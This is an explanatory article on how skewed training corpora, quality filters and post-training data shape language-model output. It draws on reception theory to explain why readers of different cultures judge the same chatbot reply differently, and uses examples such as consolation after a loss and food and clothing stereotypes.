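# Training-data bias in language models and cultural differences in how people read their output

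## What do skewed training data and differing readers have to do with each other?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the words so far. It learns from a very large collection of text, called a training corpus, and some groups of people wrote far more of that text than others. The model's readers also differ in country, language, religion, politics and temperament. Both the uneven corpus and the differences among readers affect whether an answer seems helpful or slanted. A reader who dislikes an answer can easily confuse these two influences, because they see only the answer.

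*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) includes an invented example alongside a survey of readers in five countries. A user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply hopes that the user's faith will bring them strength, and another reminds them that healing takes time. Some readers would want the religious reply and others the secular one. Neither reply contains a factual mistake, so "the model got it wrong" would be a poor description of any problem here.

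### How developers make a model

Users cannot see most of what shapes a chatbot's reply. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by how much their makers disclose. Outsiders can use a closed model but cannot inspect it. They can download a finished open-weight model, but some or all of its training data is secret. Only the makers of open-source models also publish the data and the recipe, which lets outsiders count what the corpus contains. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is open-source, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of the model's development.

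The team began with about nine trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or a piece of one), including crawled web pages and academic PDFs. They removed duplicates, decided how much of each kind to use, and repeated some of the text they rated highly. The resulting mix had about six trillion tokens.

Before training, developers usually apply a quality filter, a rule or classifier that selects web text good enough to train on. They decide what counts as good. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on three public web datasets. The makers of RefinedWeb filtered very little, those of FineWeb-Edu kept text that looked educational, and those of DCLM had a model score each page for quality. A parish newsletter or a page of condolences could plausibly pass one of these filters and fail another, even if nobody meant to filter for religion.

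Pretraining comes next and is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token across the whole mix (up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3), and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings based on its errors. If most consoling passages in the corpus mention time and healing, the model becomes more likely to mention them when it continues such a passage. Olmo 3 then went through two shorter stages, neither of which targeted consoling people. One used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other trained the model to handle long documents.

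A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably behave like an assistant until it goes through post-training, the later stages of tuning. Olmo 3 first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs in which one answer was better than the other, then received rewards for good answers to practice tasks. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this took about nine days, compared with 47 days for everything before it.

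People's choices also affect post-training, sometimes indirectly. For its LFM2 family of models, the company Liquid AI had several existing language models score example answers for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes cut-offs that varied considerably between sources of examples. If the scoring models give higher helpfulness scores to secular consolation, which would have to be tested, the new model gets more of it to imitate, even if nobody intended that.

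### What "bias" can mean

Writers on language models use "bias" for at least four different things.

Data skew is the gap between a group, language or viewpoint's share of the corpus and its share among the people concerned. In *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) give the example that a typical corpus holds far more about Christmas than about Diwali, and more about New York than about Nairobi. Anyone with access to the corpus can measure data skew without querying the model.

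Misrepresentation is a fault in the output, where the text leaves out a group, reduces it to a few stock features or describes it wrongly. Plum and colleagues mention a test question about which utensils people in China usually use. Chopsticks, spoons and forks are all correct answers, depending on the meal, but a model may answer "chopsticks" every time.

A model's values lean one way if its replies mostly favor one side on questions that have no single right answer. For example, a chatbot that consoled every grieving user in secular terms would lean secular.

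Perceived bias is a reader's judgement that a text is slanted, so two readers can judge the same text differently.

Skewed training data, slanted output and a reader's perception of slant can each occur without the others. A model trained on only a few pages about Diwali might still write an accurate paragraph on it if those pages are good. A chatbot trained on a balanced corpus could become slanted if its post-training is one-sided. And a reader can find a sentence slanted even when it is accurate and the training corpus was fair.

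A lean in values is also not always an error. Plum and colleagues warn against treating bias as automatically negative, since anyone who describes the world in language does so from some point of view, and a user may need an answer from within a particular culture. Every version of the reply to a loss has a lean, whether or not it mentions God. Even a reply that offered both religious and secular consolation would treat faith as one option among several, which is not how many believers regard it. A lean seems objectionable when everyone receives it by default and few of them can detect it.

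Some answers are still better than others. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) proposes grading a model's interpretations of literature, where several readings may be sound, by asking separately whether a response contains outright errors such as invented evidence, how well it supports its reading, and how plausible experts find that reading. Two scholars can prefer different interpretations and still agree that both are well argued. An invented Bible verse in a condolence message, however, would be an error for both the believer and the atheist.

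### Readers help to make the meaning

Scholars of television and literature studied how audiences interpret what they watch and read long before chatbots existed. *Encoding and Decoding in the television discourse* (1973), by the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, proposed a model of how broadcasts carry meaning, which he set out again in *Encoding/Decoding* (1980). Broadcasters encode an event by turning it into a story, drawing on their professional habits, assumptions and picture of the audience. Viewers then decode the story using their own frameworks. Hall's central claim is that there is "no necessary correspondence" between the two steps, so broadcasters can favour one reading but cannot guarantee that viewers will arrive at it.

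Stuart Hall distinguished three positions from which a viewer might decode a television message, using examples from British wage disputes of the 1970s. In the dominant position, the viewer interprets the message as the broadcasters encoded it and accepts that holding down wages serves the national interest. In the negotiated position, a worker agrees that everyone must accept less pay to beat inflation but still goes on strike for better pay. In the oppositional position, the viewer understands the argument but interprets every mention of the "national interest" as "class interest".

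Three readers can all understand a chatbot's sentence "healing takes time" and still respond to it differently. A reader in the dominant position takes it as ordinary kindness. A reader in the negotiated position accepts it as general advice but mourns by the rules of their own congregation. A reader in the oppositional position notices that it doesn't mention God and concludes that the chatbot's makers think faith has no place in grief.

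Hall also thought that differing readings cluster in patterns and are not just private quirks. He argued that some codes are so widespread, and learned so young, that they seem natural to the people who share them. If he is right, a slant in values will be hardest to see for the readers who share it. A secular developer, for example, may see the secular reply as neutral.

Hall presented the three positions as hypotheses that needed testing. David Morley, also at Birmingham, tested them using the BBC current affairs programme *Nationwide* and groups of viewers from different educational and occupational backgrounds. Hall's account fits language models less well in one respect. His encoders were people in broadcasting institutions who had a message to get across. A chatbot's reply comes from millions of authors who never met, the engineers who filtered their writing, and the people who judged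 the example answers, so it is much less clear whose preferred reading the reader is accepting or refusing.

In *Interpreting the Variorum* (1976), the American literary theorist Stanley Fish went further than Hall. He argued that readers produce a text's meanings rather than find them in it, using strategies they have learned from others. People who share such strategies form an interpretive community. On his account, two readers can agree because they belong to the same community, and one person can read differently on different occasions because everyone belongs to several communities and moves between them.

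Fish's best-known evidence is an anecdote from the summer of 1971. He had left a reading assignment on the blackboard, a column of surnames: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman. All were linguists except Ohman, a literary critic. Fish drew a frame around the list, wrote "p. 43" on top, and told his next class, who were studying seventeenth-century religious verse, that it was a poem of the kind they had been reading. The students immediately interpreted Jacobs as Jacob's ladder, Rosenbaum (rose tree) as the Virgin Mary, and Thorne as the crown of thorns. Fish concluded that they had found the features of a poem because they already took the list for one, rather than recognising it as a poem by its features.

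It is unclear how far to follow Fish. If readers supplied all the meaning, a model's training data would make no difference. But Fish reports, before setting the matter aside, that the students could do very little with "Hayes", which suggests that the words on the board constrained them somewhat. Hall allowed for this by arguing that encoding sets limits within which decoding works, since otherwise audiences could read whatever they liked into any message. His account lets both the data and the reader matter, and it seems the safer of the two to apply to chatbots.

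### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

There is no record of who belongs to which interpretive community, so researchers who want to compare readers, or to test a model's knowledge of different groups, use a cultural proxy, a measurable stand-in for culture. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and found that dataset makers rely more on coarse proxies than on established theories from social science. Language and country are common proxies. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) covers a different set of papers and reports that 36 percent of them use nationality.

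Language serves as a proxy for the asker's beliefs or circumstances mostly because it is convenient. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that every question to a chatbot arrives in some language, whereas the asker's beliefs or circumstances are known only if someone states them. The same paper shows that this proxy hides differences among people who share a language. A medical question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who live with different health systems and different ideas about illness.

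Grouping readers by country can put people with little in common together and leave out people who keep their culture after moving abroad. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one test that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another that equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture" and so overlooks Arabic speakers living elsewhere. National figures can also obscure ethnic, linguistic and religious minorities. If most people in a country would prefer a religious reply when they mention a loss, a study by country would describe the majority correctly but be wrong about an atheist there, and it might not cover a devout migrant from that country living in Lyon.

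*Culture is Not Trivia* reports that 28 percent of the papers it surveyed acknowledge that their proxy for culture is too coarse to capture differences within a group. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating proxies as a partial view of a culture, which seems about right. A difference between countries does not identify its cause, and it is a weak guide to any one person.

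Many of the country comparisons use the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, a pair of measurements named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The measurements come from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981.

One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) describes societies at the traditional end as emphasizing religion, close ties between parents and children, deference to authority, absolute moral standards and national pride, and as rejecting divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Societies at the secular-rational end have the opposite preferences. The other dimension runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023)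 explains this dimension as how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The two replies to a loss differ mainly on the traditional versus secular-rational dimension.

Together the two dimensions account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries in an analysis of ten survey questions. This figure concerns national averages, and people within a country can differ widely from its average. The map also becomes dated, as the 2023 version uses surveys from 2017 to 2022, with older data for some countries, according to the science news service idw. The World Values Survey is also not entirely neutral. It describes the worldwide drift towards secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression", a phrase that many people at the traditional end would dispute.

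### Following the reply from corpus to reader

With these terms it is possible to trace where the reply to a loss can go one way or the other.

The corpus and its filter determine how much religious and how much secular consolation the model learns from. Pretraining turns those amounts, roughly, into probabilities. Then, in post-training, developers often use a preference dataset, a record of which of several answers people chose. The raters, the people recruited to judge, can choose only among the answers in front of them, and a model usually wrote those answers. Zhang and colleagues see a trap in this, and a little arithmetic shows its size. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes a religious reply on any one attempt. If developers draw four replies independently, the chance that at least one is religious is

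$$1-(1-p)^4.$$

For *p* = 0.05, this is about 0.19. In roughly four sets out of five, a devout rater sees only secular replies and can only pick the one they mind least. The developers could recruit raters in proportion to the world's population and still learn almost nothing about the raters' wish for a religious reply. A modest skew from the early stages of training can therefore survive a later stage meant to account for people's preferences.

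The person who reads the reply also wrote the message that prompted it, and the message's wording and language may change the reply. Someone who mentions a funeral mass gives the model more to go on than someone who writes only five words, without making clear whether they lost a parent, a job or a court case. The user then reads the reply in light of what their communities have taught them about what decent people say to the bereaved.

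A complaint that the chatbot is biased against believers could stem from the corpus, the filter, the post-training, the reader's expectations, or several of these together, and the complaint alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers can separate the effects of data and readers with two kinds of comparison. If they show the same reply to different readers, any difference in judgement comes from the readers and the circumstances in which they read. If they train models that differ only in their data and ask each the same question, any difference in the replies beyond chance variation comes from the data. Outside the laboratory, these effects are harder to separate because readers can also influence the models. Hall noted that a television audience is a source of the message as well as its receiver, because broadcasters take their picture of the public from it. Chatbot users are in a similar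 position when developers use their choices between answers to tune the next model.

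## Whose writing is in the training data?

To judge whether a corpus underrepresents a group, researchers have to count what that group contributed. For pretraining data, the count usually starts with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that saves copies of web pages for anyone to use. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, three open corpora of mostly English text, consist entirely of pages from Common Crawl.

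### Languages on the web

In late 2025, English made up 42.1 percent of Common Crawl's pages, while 18.5 percent of the world's people spoke it, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) puts English at 40.6 percent of the July 2026 release. Japanese and German each have more than three and a half times as many pages as their share of speakers would predict, compared with 2.3 times for English and about twice for Russian. Arabic has about a sixth of the pages its share of speakers would predict. In July 2026 it had slightly fewer pages than Persian, which far fewer people speak.

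These shares depend on the method of counting. Common Crawl assigns each page one main language and counts all pages equally, regardless of length. The survey company W3Techs counts whole websites and puts English at about 50 percent. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 20 percent of web pages, barely ahead of Chinese.

| Language | Common Crawl pages, late 2025 (%) | OBDILCI's estimate for the whole web (%) | People who speak it (%) |
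|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 20.1 | 18.5 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

If OBDILCI's estimates are right, the mix of languages on the web roughly matches the mix spoken by the world's people, and much of the skew toward English comes from which pages the crawler reaches. If they are wrong, the skew arises because people publish far more in English. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya, which gives some support to the first explanation, but it doesn't measure the undercount. Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English to suggest sites for it to visit. A language's share of the crawl matters more than its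 share of the web for understanding what a model learned from.

Ready-made datasets lean further towards English. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, English-only datasets make up 57 percent of the data by volume, and Arabic ones make up 0.2 percent.

A language's share of the training data also does not show who wrote its pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) looked for state media in FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. State outlets supplied 5.3 percent of the Arabic pages and 3.4 percent of the Turkish ones, but only 0.2 percent of the Chinese ones, because there is so much other Chinese text. In several languages with little text online, outlets from one or a few states supplied 5 to 18 percent of the pages.

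Some pages have no human author. The share of pages that AI wrote or edited is growing faster in English than in other languages, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates the most recent difference at six percentage points a year. The detectors behind this estimate work better in some languages than in others, so the figure for "other languages" does not describe any one of them. Still, earlier models probably produced part of the English surplus in new crawls.

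### What outsiders cannot count

All these counts concern public data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined pretraining corpora but had to leave out those used for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. Neither company had released them, even though Llama 3 is open-weight.

Developers also say little about how they chose the data. When Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the filters of well-known models in *AboutMe*, they found some descriptions too vague to follow and others missing. Outsiders usually cannot work out how much of a commercial corpus is in each language, or which filters its makers applied and in what order. The best available substitutes are open corpora whose makers set out to imitate commercial ones, but nobody outside the companies can check how close the imitation is.

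### How a quality filter decides

Developers have good reason to filter the web, since much of it is repeated privacy notices, stray computer code, pornography and spam. Some filters are lists of rules. DeepMind's rules for its model Gopher remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, along with pages that lack common English words such as "the" and "of".

Other filters are classifiers, small programs that learn from examples to sort pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its language model of 2020. As examples of good text they used Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. As examples of ordinary text they used random pages from Common Crawl. The classifier then gives any new page a score between 0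 and 1:

$$P(\text{high quality})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n)}}$$

Here each *x* is how often a particular word or short phrase occurs on the page, each *w* is the weight the classifier learned for it, and *b* is a constant. A phrase that is common in Wikipedia and rare in the crawl gets a positive weight and raises the page's score. GPT-3's developers then sampled pages according to their scores, so a low-scoring page was less likely to enter the corpus but could still be included.

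This formula does not measure whether a page is true. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from factually reliable news outlets and articles from unreliable ones. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

To see whose writing scored well, the researchers ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers and matched the schools to census data. Articles from schools in richer, more educated and more urban places scored higher. With other factors held fixed, schools in entirely rural counties scored about seven percentage points lower on average than schools in entirely urban ones, and doubling local home values was associated with a rise of one point. These differences are modest, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained 14 percent of the variation between schools.

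Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among the opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about five points. The comparison between schools did not account for subject, so some of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what students chose, or had the chance, to write about. That would not make the filter fairer to the students whose articles it scored low, but it suggests that the cause may be the choice of example texts.

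Newer filters use other examples. The educational filter behind FineWeb-Edu, for instance, learned from grades that a language model had given to sample pages.

### Which web authors the filters drop

School newspapers are a narrow kind of writing. Lucy and colleagues covered far more of the web by using "about me" and "about us" pages, where authors describe themselves. They collected these pages from 10.3 million websites and extracted each site's topic, its country where possible, and the occupations individual authors gave. They then ran ten filters, six for quality and four for identifying English, on another page from each site.

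In a simulation that dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, the GPT-3 type of filter removed 33 percent of the pages by home inspectors and 24 percent of those by realtors. When only the highest-scoring tenth was kept, 38 percent of the pages by news correspondents and 37 percent of those by game developers remained. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to get lower quality scores, though the relationship was weak.

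Lucy and colleagues found that filters removed a larger share of pages from organisations than from individuals, although they had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. Many of the organisations were shops with short pages of product names.

Some of the filters favoured religious websites. When only the top tenth of pages was kept, a filter that measures how closely a page's wording resembles Wikipedia's kept 19 percent of the pages from sites about God and church, and one of the English identifiers kept 21 percent. So if a chatbot's condolences sound secular, these filters are probably not the reason, at least for English text. The filters trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news and media sites instead.

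The English identifiers disadvantaged people in Asia. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but contained local names that the program misidentified as another language. Others mixed English with Chinese or another language, and the programs are built for pages in one language. Asian pages still scored lowest on all four identifiers after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length. An English corpus can therefore leave out an author in Taipei who writes in English to reach more readers.

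Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately. Developers usually apply several in a row, and the combined effect could be larger or smaller than these figures.

### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English that many Black Americans use, and it has its own grammatical rules. For instance, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. Deas and colleagues searched 12 open corpora for African American Language using a classifier trained on tweets.

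Deas and colleagues found very little African American Language in the corpora. It made up 0.18 percent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which its makers filtered only lightly, 0.07 percent in C4 and 0.007 percent in the first version of RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu it made up 0.0009 percent, or fewer than one document in 100,000. African American Language is surely underrepresented relative to the US population, as Deas and colleagues say, but the size of the gap is harder to state because its speakers often write in mainstream English online and these corpora also contain English from other countries.

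Three native speakers with training in linguistics then read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. Even in the group of texts where the classifier did best, the readers saw features of African American Language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms containing rappers' names. Of the texts that showed such features, the readers judged that 51 percent were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those did not look like human writing, and some of the rest came from companies imitating the style to sell things. About 12 percent of the documents that the classifier found in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics.

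A model that trains on C4 therefore learns this variety partly from songs, spam and advertisements, and adding more of the same web text would not help much. The readers also judged about a quarter of the texts in C4 to reinforce stereotypes, but this figure is weak evidence because they agreed with one another no more than expected by chance.

Filtering has further reduced the amount of African American Language. C4's makers removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. Deas and colleagues' counts before and after this step imply that it removed about 37 percent of the African American Language documents, compared with about 8 percent of all documents. The filter did remove many texts that the readers found inappropriate, as C4's makers intended.

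Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English, the variety common in news and on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 gave African American Language lower average scores. Two of the other three were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains so little African American Language. Average scores do not show how many pages each filter would remove. Some of the difference may also come from length, since the mainstream texts were about 50 percent longer on average and longer texts tended to get higher scores in both earlier studies.

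Another test compared transcripts of spoken conversation, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the filters scored the conversations highest, which are the best evidence of how people talk, but few such transcripts exist online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

### From web pages to practice tasks

Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, and developers choose it for different purposes. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) compared the stages by tagging 5.6 million items from ten datasets. The researchers work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and used the company's model Command A to tag the items. An item counted as cultural if it dealt with a group's traditions, values, behaviour or stereotypes, or contained looser references such as a local currency. Translation requests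 usually counted too.

| Dataset | Use or source | Languages | Cultural items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 80 | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct | Example answers | 114 | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences | 64 | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning tasks | 32 | 0.8 |
| Aya | Example answers from volunteers | 109 | 68.0 |
| PRISM | Preferences from recruited users | 11 | 50.3 |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations with chatbots | 103 | 23.9 |

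Dolci Instruct is the set of example answers that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for Olmo 3. Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline in the cultural share of the data from one stage to the next, but in their own figures the share is larger in the preference data than in the example answers. The drop between pretraining and the later stages is much clearer.

Their main explanation is subject matter. Mathematics accounts for 42 percent of the tagged Dolci items and 89 percent of OpenThoughts, but less than 0.1 percent of the CulturaX sample, and it rarely includes cultural content. The study's figures for each subject allow a rough check. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects and kept its own rate of cultural items within each, its cultural share would rise from 12 to about 26 percent. If CulturaX had Dolci's mix, its share would fall from 65 to about 35 percent. Depending on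 which calculation is used, subject matter explains between a quarter and a little over half of the drop.

The rest of the gap is within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, 88 percent of the CulturaX items were cultural, compared with 49 percent in Dolci. Some of this difference may come from how the data was tagged. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents from CulturaX, but only the users' prompts in the post-training data, on the assumption that a cultural prompt would get a cultural answer. A long web page has more room for a passing cultural reference than a one-line request. A prompt without cultural content can also have a cultural answer. "I'm struggling with a loss" would probably be tagged as not cultural, even if the example answer recommended prayer.

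The 65 percent figure has another weakness. The team sampled 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each other language, so English made up little more than a tenth of the sample. A model trained on the corpus in its natural proportions would get a different mix.

People also disagree about what counts as cultural. Three native speakers in each of seven language groups (counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately) tagged 100 prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, their agreement on the culture tag ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Command A's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. With tags this uncertain, the difference between 12 and 18 percent may mean little. The figure of under 1 percent for reasoning data is more reliable, because few people would call mathematics problems cultural.

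### More languages, more places

Sahu and colleagues tested whether adding languages to a dataset raises its share of cultural items. They added languages to each dataset one at a time, from the largest language to the smallest. The share of cultural items soon levelled off, although the number of countries and regions in those items kept rising.

The two results are compatible because adding Amharic text brings in product pages and technical help as well as writing about weddings, so the proportion of cultural text need not change much. But the cultural text it adds is mostly about new places. In CulturaX, 73 percent of the cultural items in Amharic that mention a place are about Ethiopia, and 74 percent of those in Portuguese are about Brazil. Translation adds no new places or culture, since an American word problem translated into Swahili is still about the same American shop.

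The data in one language can also represent some of its speakers much better than others. Spain accounts for 32 percent of the located cultural items in Spanish and Mexico for 13 percent, although Mexico has more than twice as many people.

A dataset's cultural share depends more on the source of its data than on the number of languages it covers. Dolci and Aya each cover more than 100 languages, but Aya's cultural share is over five times as large. Volunteers around the world wrote Aya's prompts, while Dolci combines existing and partly synthetic data with a heavy emphasis on mathematics. Aya is also much smaller, with about 200,000 items to Dolci's two million.

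Cultural matters come up about twice as often in users' chatbot conversations as in Dolci's prompts, judging by the 24 percent figure for ShareLM. Developers could bring post-training closer to real use by drawing on such conversations, but the users in public chat records are not typical of the world's population either. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats. English accounted for 76 percent of them, although only about 26 percent of internet users speak English, by the estimate the paper uses. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared in one conversation each.

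## How does an uneven corpus turn into uneven or stereotyped answers?

A group's share of the material can be smaller or larger in a model's answers than in its training corpus. Page counts therefore show what the model had the chance to learn, but not what it will write when someone asks about Zambian cooking, for example.

### What next-word training rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a phrase about dinner occurs 100 times in the corpus, and "rice" follows it 90 times and "injera", an Ethiopian flatbread, 10 times. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 gets an average penalty of 0.69, while one that gives "rice" 0.9 and "injera" 0.1 gets the lowest possible average, 0.33.

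So the penalty alone pushes the model to copy the corpus's proportions, without exaggerating them. In practice, rare associations tend to appear in answers even less often than their share of the corpus would predict. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which models periodically forgot facts during pretraining. A model retained a fact only if it came up again before the model had forgotten it, which is less likely for a dish that few pages mention. The paper also cites evidence that models overgeneralize from common knowledge, which then crowds out rarer knowledge on the same subject.

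The settings for generating text can widen the gap further. Developers often adjust a number called the temperature, *T*, which turns each probability *p* into

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model writes "injera" one time in ten. At 0.5 it does so about one time in 82, and the probability approaches zero as the temperature does. This could be why a model answers "chopsticks" every time, even if it has learned about the other utensils.

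### Tracing dishes and clothes back to the corpus

Researchers need a model whose corpus they can search to connect particular answers with particular pages. Li and colleagues used OLMo-7B, an older relative of Olmo 3, and its pretraining corpus, Dolma. They had the model continue unfinished sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat". The clothing version ended with "is probably wearing". For each of 110 cultures (countries or territories), they collected 300 continuations per topic, divided equally among "he", "she" and "my neighbor". Another language model then extracted 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different pieces of clothing from the continuations.

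Their method, MEMOED, first decides which documents could have taught the model to link an item with a culture. It compares how often a document mentions the culture, by country or nationality, with how often it mentions all other cultures together:

$$d_{\text{SNR}}=\log_2\left(\frac{\text{mentions of this culture}}{\text{mentions of all other cultures}+\epsilon}\right)$$

The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero, and "SNR" stands for signal-to-noise ratio. A page that mentions India six times and other countries twice has a ratio of log₂(3), or about 1.6. A page counts as evidence for a link between India and biryani if its ratio is at least zero and "India" or "Indian" occurs within 2,048 tokens of "biryani". That is the longest stretch of text the model processed at once during training.

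A page with two mentions of India and three of other countries has a ratio of about −0.6. Pages with a ratio between −1 and 0 count only if the culture and the item appear within two sentences of each other, since a page about many countries may still contain a good passage about one. A page with one mention of India and three of other countries has a ratio of about −1.6, which is too low to count.

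Next comes a contribution score for each pair of item and culture:

$$C=\frac{\text{documents that count as evidence for the pair}}{\text{all documents that contain the item}}$$

If 1,000 documents contained "biryani" and 300 of them counted as evidence for India, India's score would be 0.3. The researchers calculate this score for every culture for which the model produced the item, and then measure how far each score stands out from the rest:

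$$z=\frac{C-\text{mean of the scores}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

They call the item memorized for a culture if *z* is at least 2.6. Biryani passes this test for India, while roast turkey doesn't pass it for any culture. For items that the model produced for five cultures or fewer, *z* is unstable, so the highest-scoring culture qualifies if its score is above 1/110.

Among *n* scores, no *z* can be larger than √(*n* − 1), which is 2.24 for six cultures and 2.45 for seven. Under these rules, an item that the model produced for six or seven cultures therefore can't count as memorized, even if all the evidence points to one of them. MEMOED probably misses some memorized items for this reason, though how many is unclear.

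### Four kinds of association

By this test, 46 percent of the foods and 26 percent of the clothes were memorized. Li and colleagues sort nearly all the rest into three other kinds of association.

A diffuse association is an item, such as chicken or a t-shirt, that the model produced for at least half of the cultures without strong evidence linking it to any of them. Cross-culture generalization occurs when the model memorizes an item for one culture and produces it for another, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbor. A weak association is an item that is a vaguer version or a combination of other items. "Robe" can derive from "kimono", and "black t-shirt" from "t-shirt". The researchers found the vaguer versions by having a tuned version of the model define each memorized item, then looking for other items whose wording matched the definitions.

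| Association | Share of different foods (%) | Share of different clothes (%) | Share of food answers (%) | Share of clothing answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 46 | 26 | 4 | 1 |
| Diffuse | 4 | 11 | 79 | 91 |
| Cross-culture | (counted as memorized) | (counted as memorized) | 11 | 4 |
| Weak, from memorized items | 31 | 32 | 5 | 3 |
| Weak, from diffuse items | 8 | 33 | under 1 | under 1 |

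The 46 percent figure counts each different food once, so miso soup and rice carry equal weight however often the model wrote them. Memorized foods made up only 4 percent of the answers in an average culture, because the model kept repeating a few common items. That share varied widely between cultures: it was 42 percent for Mexico and zero for Trinidad and Tobago. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorized item at all.

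Frequency in the corpus partly explains this. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorized items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Almost all diffuse clothing items occurred at least 1,000 times as often in Dolma as the memorized ones. When a culture had many food or clothing documents, its memorized items also appeared more often in answers about other cultures, but weak associations did not show this pattern.

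However, the correlation for memorized items is partly built into the method. A country that appears on more pages will also appear near more dishes, which raises its contribution scores whether or not the model has learned anything. Li and colleagues did not remove documents and retrain the model to see whether its answers changed. They repeated part of the analysis for ten cultures on a later version of OLMo-7B, which had a partly different corpus, and found similar correlations.

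The researchers also asked 257 people born in eight of the countries, all living in the United States, whether items were emblematic of their culture. The participants' answers agreed well with MEMOED for clothing and less well for food. Some disagreements involved clothes that people in a country do wear but few would call emblematic. For example, MEMOED classed the business suit as memorized for Japan and the Western-style bridal gown as memorized for India.

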